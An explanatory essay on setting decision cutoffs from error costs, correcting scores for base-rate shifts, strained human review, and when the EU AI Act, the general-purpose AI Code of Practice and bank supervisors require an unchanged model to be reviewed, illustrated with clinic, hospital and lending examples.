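Decision software often produces a score and lets the hospital or bank choose the cutoff. A 10% chance of infection may justify a blood test but not an operation, so the two decisions can need different cutoffs for the same score.

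Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is right. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even that hypothesis, but counted Rudner's argument among the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas adds the more practical point that researchers make choices long before anyone else sees a result, and people who use the result can't undo them. In animal tests of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Similarly, if developers of a lending model count only borrowers who fall 90 days behind as bad, someone who was 60 days late counts as good, and a loan officer can't change that by moving the cutoff for approving loans.

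The argument has critics. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that letting social values set the standard of evidence invites wishful thinking and makes scientific disagreements harder to resolve. But they separate scientific conclusions from practical decisions, and refusing a loan is a practical decision. Sterkenburg (2025) argues in *Values in machine learning* that some of the arguments for why algorithms must contain value judgements are too hasty, but agrees that building algorithms in practice introduces such judgements.

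The main point about cutoffs still holds despite the objections. If wrong refusals start to do more damage, Marta's bank needs stronger evidence before it refuses someone, even if every applicant's score is the same as last year.

### Working out the best cutoff

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to turn the costs of mistakes into a cutoff. Suppose a patient in Example B has a probability p of having the disease. Operating carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × 10, because the patient may be healthy. Sending the patient home carries an expected harm of p × 50. Operating is better when

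(1 − p) × 10 < p × 50,

which means when p is above 10/60, or about 0.17. If correct decisions cost nothing, the general rule is

best cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The hospital should therefore operate on some people who are probably healthy. Similarly, Elkan points out that it can be rational to block a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

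The card example also shows how a cutoff can vary with the stakes of each case. Suppose the bank gains $20 by blocking a fraud and loses $20 by blocking an honest customer. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraud loses all of it. The bank should then block a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. If large payments became more common, this rule would already apply a lower cutoff to them, whereas a single cutoff would let too many large frauds through.

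Marta's bank could do something similar. It might give a default a weight of 5, a wrongly refused television loan a weight of 1, and a wrongly refused loan for a car needed for work a weight of 3. It would then refuse the television loan above a 17% chance of default and the car loan above 38%. It would lose more money on car loans, and applicants would have a reason to say they need a car for work, so the bank would have to check whether they do.

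The costs also need a consistent baseline. Elkan criticises a cost table, published with a set of German loan data, that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to lending to a bad one. The 1 stands for lost profit, but the table omits the profit on a good loan. By its figures, making four good loans is 6 units better than having one good customer approved, one good customer refused, one bad customer approved and one bad customer refused, when the bank would really be 8 units better off. The best cutoff is a one-in-six chance that the customer is bad either way, so the mistake does little damage to lending decisions, but it would distort a limit on total harm.

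### Correcting scores for a new base rate

The cutoff of 0.17 works only if patients who score 0.17 have a 17% chance of disease. When the base rate changes, the same score from an unchanged model corresponds to a different chance of disease.

In the first year, 5% of all patients had the disease. Of 100 patients who scored 0.10 that year, 10 had it and 90 didn't. In the second year, 20% of all patients have the disease, so people with it are four times as common and people without it are 80/95 as common. If the model's scores are distributed the same way within each group as before, the 10 become 40 and the 90 become about 76. Among patients who score 0.10, the chance of disease is now 40 in 116, or about 35%.

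Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the calculation as a formula. For a score s,

corrected score = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s)),

where a is the new base rate divided by the old one (here 4), and b is the same ratio for people without the disease (here 0.84).

A patient with a score of 0.10 was below the cutoff in the first year but is well above it in the second. A corrected score of 0.17 matches an uncorrected score of 0.04. If the hospital's cutoff was 0.17 and it keeps using uncorrected scores, it should lower the cutoff to 0.04 and select more than 2,600 patients.

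Raising the cutoff to bring selections for surgery back down from 2,600 to the usual 1,400 would increase expected harm, though a manager who sees the rise may want to do it. Of the 1,200 people removed from the list, at most 800 could be healthy, so at least 400 would have the disease. Misses would rise from 200 to at least 600, and expected harm from 18,000 to at least 30,000.

Raising the cutoff may be right if something other than more disease is causing the extra alerts. The correction assumes a pure base-rate shift, which leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The sepsis results from Boston don't fit that assumption, since specificity was much lower for older patients than for younger ones. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial check. If only the base rate has changed, the model's AUROC should stay the same, so a real change in AUROC rules the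 correction out. A steady AUROC doesn't prove the correction applies, and measuring AUROC requires labels.

The hospital may not know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues propose estimating it from the scores. The average score among the new patients gives a first estimate. The hospital corrects every score using that estimate, averages the corrected scores to get a better one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

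They tested this on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of new cases, the method estimated 14.7%. Correcting with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true base rate. The correction barely changed accuracy for base rates between 40% and 60%.

The method needs a reasonably accurate model to begin with, a condition that later research rarely mentions, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* adds that a model used at one fixed cutoff needs trustworthy probabilities only near that cutoff, but one facing an uncertain base rate needs them across a whole range, which for this hospital runs from 0.04 to 0.17. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which uses the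 correction for comparison, also points out that no correction can recover the right answer if an earlier step has already excluded it. Similarly, a patient whom nobody refers for screening has no score to correct.

Frequent adjustments can also do harm. In the Bitcoin study, Bhatt and Sharma kept the model fixed and reset the cutoff using labelled transactions from the most recent periods. Using the last two periods raised the average loss from 202 to 222 when a miss counted 10 times as much as a false alarm, and from 360 to 443 when it counted 25 times as much. Using the last five made little difference at the lower weight but still raised the loss at the higher one. With so few recent cases, the new cutoff partly reflected chance. This is a good reason not to reset a cutoff after every unusual month. It isn't evidence against the formula, because they chose each cutoff directly from recent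 errors instead of correcting the scores for a new base rate.

### When there isn't time to check every case

The cutoff that is best in theory may create more work than people can do. Suppose doctors at the hospital check every patient the model selects before anyone operates, and they have 250 hours a year for this. They would have almost 11 minutes for each of the 1,400 cases in the first year, but less than six for each of the 2,600 cases in the second.

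This could reverse one of the results from Example B. The model's false alarms fall from 950 to 800, but more of them could get past the doctors. If the doctors catch 60% of false alarms when they have 11 minutes and 30% when they have six (invented figures), unnecessary operations rise from 380 to 560.

An organisation can also keep requiring human review long after the review has stopped being much of a check. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI can multiply decisions cheaply, but the capacity to examine them grows only if someone pays for it. It cites reports that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a batch system. At that speed, the hospital could get through all 2,600 cases in 52 minutes.

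Even people with enough time may not catch a model's mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. They separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than with no AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of more than 100% suggests that, on average, they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

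The participants had handled some of those cases easily without AI, and they didn't reliably notice when its predictions were wrong. But most of them were students, and the largest drop came from the worst predictions, not typical ones. The experiment didn't vary workload, so it can't show how much worse a six-minute check is than an 11-minute one. Still, it suggests that the hospital should measure how many errors its doctors catch instead of assuming a check makes the system safe.

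The hospital has at least four ways to deal with the shortage.

**Raising the cutoff** costs no money and takes effect immediately, but getting back to 1,400 cases means sending home at least 400 people with the disease. It makes sense only if the rushed checks do even more damage, or as a stopgap while the hospital arranges something better.

The hospital could **add staff**. Giving all 2,600 cases the old 11 minutes would take about 464 hours, 214 more than the hospital has. Those extra hours are roughly an eighth of a full-time job and probably good value here. But a hospital in a situation like Michigan's in April 2020 may have no one to spare.

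The doctors should rank the cases and give more time to those where a mistake would be serious and a doctor could plausibly change the decision. They shouldn't simply start with the highest scores, because a patient who scores 0.95 probably needs less thought than one who scores 0.20. If half the cases are clear enough for a three-minute check, the other half can have about eight and a half minutes each. However, some of the worst errors may be among the cases that look clear.

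The hospital could use a milder default action by sending selected patients for a second test instead of straight to surgery. If that test is always right and a false alarm then causes 2 units of harm instead of 10, expected harm in the second year falls from 18,000 to 11,600. The 1,800 correctly selected patients would wait longer for surgery, so the change is worthwhile only if the delay causes each of them less than about 3.6 units of harm.

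A milder action also changes the best cutoff. With weights of 2 and 50, the cutoff falls to about 0.04, so the hospital should test more people than it would have operated on. Similarly, a platform that replaces automatic removals with warning labels during a war could reasonably label more posts than it would have removed, as long as a label prevents most of the harm from the worst ones.

For this hospital, extra staff and a second test both look better than a higher cutoff. A bank could combine ranking with a milder default by sending applications like Marta's to a loan officer instead of refusing them automatically. That would help only if the officer had time to read them.

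### Risk tiers for general-purpose models

A hospital can set limits for its screening model because it knows what the model is for, but the maker of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how it will be used. The main European rules for general-purpose models start from a model's capabilities.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign must normally define measurable risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", with at least one tier above the model's current level. Adding other measures, such as risk estimates, is optional.

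Suppose a company's second risk tier begins when a model can break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. In January, its model can't do this. By June, the share of the model's work involving hospital and power company networks has grown from 1% to 5%. Its abilities haven't changed, so it stays in the first tier, even though many more of its mistakes could now cut off someone's care or electricity.

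Companies have good reasons to start with capabilities. A company can test them before release, when there is no use to measure. Use can also change within days, and a company that publishes its model for download may never learn what people do with it. If the main worry is deliberate misuse, a tier based on capability gives some warning of what a determined attacker could do, even if such attackers are rare today.

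Those reasons weaken once a model is in wide use. The company then has at least some evidence of what people use it for, and two models in the same tier may differ greatly in how much harm their mistakes do.

Besides tiers, the Code requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, monitor the model's effects after release, and judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin for changes and uncertainties, and if the risk becomes unacceptable, they must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it. A large enough change in use could therefore require a company to act even if its model stays in the same tier. But each company proposes its own criteria, and many of the shifts described here, such as more people asking a chatbot about chest pain, may not count as systemic risk.

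A company could add a tier based on use, but it would face the same choices as the clinic and the hospital. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million health questions a month, and one answer in 100,000 leads to serious harm. That is 100 serious cases a month, or 200 if the number of questions doubles. A tier based on the number of serious cases would push the company to refuse health questions, including from people who have no doctor to ask. A tier based on serious cases per million requests would avoid that, but the company could lower its rate by attracting more requests unrelated to health, such as requests for recipes.

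## What should trigger a new review

A risk limit works only if somebody regularly compares it with what the system is doing. Reviews take time, so organisations need rules for when to hold one. A review trigger is an event or measurement that requires someone to reassess a system already in use. Most triggers in laws, supervisory guidance and company policies are one of five kinds. The table applies each kind to the clinic in Example A, whose callers were sicker after the nearest emergency department closed, although its model was still right 95% of the time.

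| Trigger | What sets it off | Would it catch the change at the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system | A new model version, cutoff or data source | No, because the clinic changed nothing |
| Elapsed time | A date in the calendar | Yes, but late, and only if the reviewer looks at the decision mix |
| Falling performance | Accuracy or a similar measure drops below a limit | No, unless the measure weights errors by their stakes |
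| Changed use or exposure | A new purpose, more cases or different cases | Only if the rule counts different callers as a change |
| Incident | A mistake hurts someone, or nearly does | Perhaps, after the harm |

Waiting for a yearly review would allow many more serious errors. After the emergency department closes, 100 of the clinic's 2,000 weekly calls are high-stakes, up from 20. At an error rate of 5%, the model makes four more wrong high-stakes decisions every week. If the closure comes at a random point in the year, the next review is six months away on average, and the model makes about 100 extra serious errors before then.

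Incidents may come to light sooner but are hard to interpret. Suppose one in 50 wrong high-stakes decisions causes an injury that somebody traces to the phone line. The clinic would learn of about one such injury a year with the old callers and five with the new ones. The first report after the closure would arrive after about ten weeks on average, and it would look just like the one the clinic usually got each year.

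That leaves changed use or exposure, which can mean a new purpose, a change in volume, or a change in the kinds of cases. Only a rule about the kinds of cases would catch Example A, because the clinic still uses the model to sort calls and the number of calls is the same.

### An unchanged system under the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Suppose the clinic is in the EU and bought the phone model from a software company, and the model counts as high-risk.

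A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the same edition, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. A change in who phones the clinic isn't a change to the system, so it probably doesn't qualify.

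The clinic's best argument for a new assessment would be that the model's intended purpose had changed. Under the Act, intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified. If the instructions said the model was for towns with an emergency department nearby, the clinic could make this argument, though the company might reply that the clinic was using the product wrongly. The argument would be very weak if the instructions said only "for sorting calls to a clinic".

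Even some deliberate changes are hard to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical retailer whose hiring tool passed its assessment for entry-level jobs. The retailer might start using the tool for all its jobs, or use the vendor's settings page to lower the shortlist cutoff. CERRE treats both as unclear cases. If a nearby factory closed and the tool began to reject people with few other chances of work, it would be even harder to identify a trigger for review, because the retailer would have changed nothing.

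CERRE's hospital example is closer to this shift. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. The ward system now receives different ratings and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. When CERRE published the paper in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

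The provider's continuing duties are more promising. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, using what it learns from monitoring. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which is similar to expected harm. At the clinic, the chance that a call leads to a wrong high-stakes decision has risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400, so risk has increased under the Act's definition. The provider must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable.

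Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The software company can't reopen the emergency department, but it could change the model's cutoff for sending an ambulance or advise clinics to have a nurse check calls about chest pain, so the risk probably still falls under Article 9.

First the company has to find out that the callers have changed. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Because those include acceptable risk under Article 9, a thorough provider would ask its customers about their decision mix. But Article 72 doesn't mention the mix, and a provider that collected only accuracy figures might think it had done enough. Recital 155, on the purpose of this monitoring, singles out systems that keep learning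 after sale, which the clinic's model does not. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could close much of the gap by asking in the template for the decision mix at approval and today.

The clinic is better placed to notice the change, and Article 26 also requires it, as the deployer, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the clinic has reason to think that the model may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 79 takes its definition of "presenting a risk" from a general EU law on product checks. Broadly, a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

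The clinic would have to decide whether five serious errors a week instead of one crosses that line. If so, Article 26 provides no milder step than suspension, which could leave callers waiting for hours. This gives the clinic a reason not to examine the errors too closely. It may also have deleted the logs it needs to compare this winter's calls with last winter's, since the Act requires it to keep them for only six months.

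Article 82 fits this shift best. It applies when a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to other public interests. The authority must then require the provider or another operator, possibly the clinic, to remove the risk, and it can set a deadline. Nobody has to show that the system has changed or become less accurate. But the authority begins an evaluation only when it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, so it depends on somebody else to notice that callers are sicker and report it.

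These provisions will have little effect for at least a year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 9 and 26 and most of the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Articles 72 and 82 will apply to few systems before those dates.

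The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly. If the first date applies and the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, however much its customers' callers change. Read literally, the exemption rules out even Article 82. The first condition of a shift toward high-stakes decisions is that the model stays unchanged, which also keeps it exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a publicly run clinic would eventually get more protection than a private one.

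### The six-month report on general-purpose models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* bases its risk tiers on capabilities, but its rules on reviews depend more on use. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model it covers, describing how people use the model, how the company expects them to use it, and why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's use, even if the model is the same.

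The company must list foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and it must also update its report if one of them comes true. In the earlier example, a model's work on hospital and power company networks grew from 1% to 5% of the total. If the company had written that its justification assumed a share of no more than 3%, it would now have to update its report. This is very close to a trigger based on decision mix, but the company decides which conditions to list.

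A separate rule in Measure 7.6 requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. The company can skip it if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed since the last one. Propensities are tendencies, such as making things up, and affordances include access to tools. The list doesn't include how the model is used. A change in use is still a reason to update the report once the company knows about it. But if the model stays the same, the company can skip the regular update, which might have revealed a change in use it hadn't noticed, and the full risk assessment that goes with it.

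How much this matters depends partly on what counts as an affordance. An appendix to the Code lists access to critical infrastructure and the number of users under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but doesn't specify which are affordances. If more customers connected the model to electric utilities' networks, the company would find it hard to claim that the model's affordances hadn't changed. The company could claim the waiver much more easily if the same number of people asked a chatbot about chest pain instead of recipes.

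The Code also requires companies to monitor their models after release, partly to learn whether a report needs updating. At least once a year, they must assess whether their risk procedures suit the way people use those models. This assessment has no waiver, but it covers the company's procedures rather than one model's risks.

The deadlines are also uneven. A company must report a death involving its model within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. For a change in use, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could fix the larger problem by adding use to the waiver's list, so that a company could skip the six-monthly update only if it had checked that people were still using the model in much the same way. This would add some work for companies, but they already have to describe the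 model's use in the original report.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, comes closer to a general rule on changed exposure. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, it expects banks and insurers to give each model a risk rating that determines how often and how closely they review it. The rating can reflect the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers and the model's effects on customers. Banks and insurers should update the rating after a trigger event, such as a drop in performance or a material change in the model's use or data.

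Suppose Marta's bank is Canadian, and the share of its applicants who need a car for work and are refused a loan rises from 3% to 9%. The bank gets as many applications as before, so the portfolio's size and growth don't raise the rating. It still uses the scorecard for the same loans. OSFI's examples of significant data changes are new sources, altered definitions and shifts in data quality, and none of these has happened. The effects on customers have clearly become more serious, and a careful bank would raise the rating for that reason if it noticed the change.

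The guideline calls for monitoring changes in a model's inputs and in whatever it is modelling, with thresholds set in advance and a procedure for escalating problems. The bank could also monitor the share of high-stakes refusals, which would be a better trigger for review. It may see little reason to, because OSFI defines model risk as adverse financial impact, including damage to reputation, and a refusal that leads to Marta losing her job may have no such effect on the bank.

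US guidance is less demanding. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators say they won't criticise a bank for not following their 2026 guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new. If a bank's chatbot went from answering questions about opening hours to advising people who can't pay their mortgages, the guidance would not apply.

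For the models it does cover, the guidance contains two useful ideas. A bank may supervise a minor model lightly, but it should watch for conditions that could make the model important. It should also check whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's clients, exposures or markets change. At Marta's bank, new applicants would be a reason to check the scorecard, but the bank would find that accuracy was still 89% and would probably stop there.

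Like OSFI, the US regulators suggest portfolio size as a measure of how much depends on a model, so a bank that relied on that measure could miss the same change. The US rules may change. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three regulators, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that the new guidance doesn't cover.

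### A trigger for the clinic

None of these rules would tell the clinic which number should lead to which action, so it would have to write its own trigger. It should start when it approves the model, by recording:

- the model's version and cutoffs
- the rules for sorting calls into categories, and the weight of an error in each
- the decision mix
- the error rate in each category
- the outside facts that the mix depends on, such as an emergency department nearby.

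The last item takes little effort and could be the most useful. A hospital will usually announce a closure well in advance, so the clinic could start its review before the extra calls begin.

The clinic then needs limits, a person responsible for each step, and a deadline. The numbers below are only one possible choice.

| Step | What sets it off | Who acts, and how fast | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
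| Check | 34 or more high-stakes calls in a week, a slow rise on the CUSUM chart, or a change in a recorded fact | Senior nurse, 2 working days | Finds out whether the callers changed or only the way staff record them |
| Review | High-stakes share above 1.5% over four weeks, or expected harm above 175 per 1,000 calls | Medical director, 10 working days | Orders an extra audit, and has nurses recheck high-stakes calls in the meantime |
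| Restrict | Nurses would probably make fewer serious errors than the model | Medical director, same day | Gives high-stakes calls to nurses |
| Suspend | The clinic would do less harm without the model altogether | Clinic's board, 2 working days | Switches the model off |

In Example A, the first week after the closure brings 100 high-stakes calls. Adding the 20 calls from each of the three normal weeks before it gives 160 out of 8,000, or 2%, so the clinic passes the review limit at once. The nurse confirms by the following Tuesday that the callers are sicker, and the director has to decide within two more weeks. By then the model has made about 12 extra serious errors, compared with about 100 under a yearly review, and the nurses' rechecks may have caught some of the 12.

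The limit on the share of high-stakes calls is harder to dispute because that share doesn't depend on anyone's harm weights or on an old audit. The harm limit, set at 25% above last year's level, also covers other changes. Even if high-stakes calls stayed at 1%, it would trigger a review if intermediate calls rose from 9% to about 17%, or if the error rate on high-stakes calls rose from 5% to 8.5%.

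At ten minutes a call, nurses could recheck or take over the 100 high-stakes calls in about 17 hours a week. Taking over all 2,000 calls would need 333 hours, or about nine full-time nurses, so the clinic should rarely reach the last step. If nurses get 3% of high-stakes calls wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, the third step prevents about two serious errors a week. An audit of 180 calls can't reliably distinguish a 3% error rate from a 5% one, so the director may have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Until then, it is sensible to continue the rechecks.

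The director shouldn't also be responsible for keeping nursing costs down. The Code similarly suggests that at AI companies, the executive who monitors risks should not also run the business that creates them.

After the review, the clinic needs a reference mix to compare future calls with. It should change that reference only when the director signs a new approval, and keep the original on file. If it automatically used the previous year's mix, the share of high-stakes calls could grow by 20% a year and reach 2.5% after five years without ever passing a limit set 50% above the reference. If it never updated the reference, the alarm could stay on for years, as it did in the Lending Club study.

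### Cost, gaming and blame

An audit of 500 calls prompted by a trigger like this would take 83 hours of a doctor's time, at ten minutes per call. For a clinic with 104,000 calls a year, that averages about three seconds per call. A practice with 50 calls a week would have to review almost a fifth of its yearly calls to do the same audit. It could instead review every high-stakes call, about 26 a year, and rely on the software company to combine its results with those of similar customers.

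False alarms are a smaller problem for the review than for the weekly check. The clinic expects 80 high-stakes calls in four weeks, and chance alone would almost never push that number above the limit of 120. A hard winter could, but then the callers really would be sicker. If the clinic anticipates this, it could record a separate winter mix at approval.

Relabelling is harder to prevent, because managers who want to avoid a review can press staff to record serious calls as routine or intermediate. In Example A, they would have to move at least 70 of the 100 high-stakes calls each week to bring the high-stakes share back to 1.5%. If they recorded them all as intermediate, a doctor auditing 160 intermediate calls would find about 30 that belonged in the higher category, which would be difficult to explain. Small rises are easier to hide. If the true share were 1.8%, moving seven calls a week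 would be enough, and the same audit would find about six, which could pass for honest disagreement. The clinic can reduce the temptation by fixing the sorting rules at approval and having someone outside the phone service apply them to a sample of calls.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, which gives them a way to avoid a later review. The software company could declare that it foresees anywhere from 1% to 30% high-stakes calls, so that no likely change would count as unforeseen. But if high-stakes calls replaced routine ones until they reached 30%, expected harm would be about 11 times last year's level. An assessor should accept a range this wide only if the company shows that the risk would still be acceptable at 30%.

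The software company may also object that it didn't close the emergency department and shouldn't answer for the consequences. That is a fair point about blame, but a review doesn't have to assign any. The Code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar rule for changes in decision mix would also help clinics, since an injured caller could use a clinic's own measurements of expected harm against it.

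The clinic should do most of the work, since it hears the callers and can reassign its nurses. The company should say which mix of calls it tested, pass on warnings and adjust the cutoffs if necessary. It can also spot patterns across clinics, which no single clinic can do. If 40 of its 200 customers report more high-stakes calls in the same month, the cause is probably wider than one closed department, and the company can warn the other 160.
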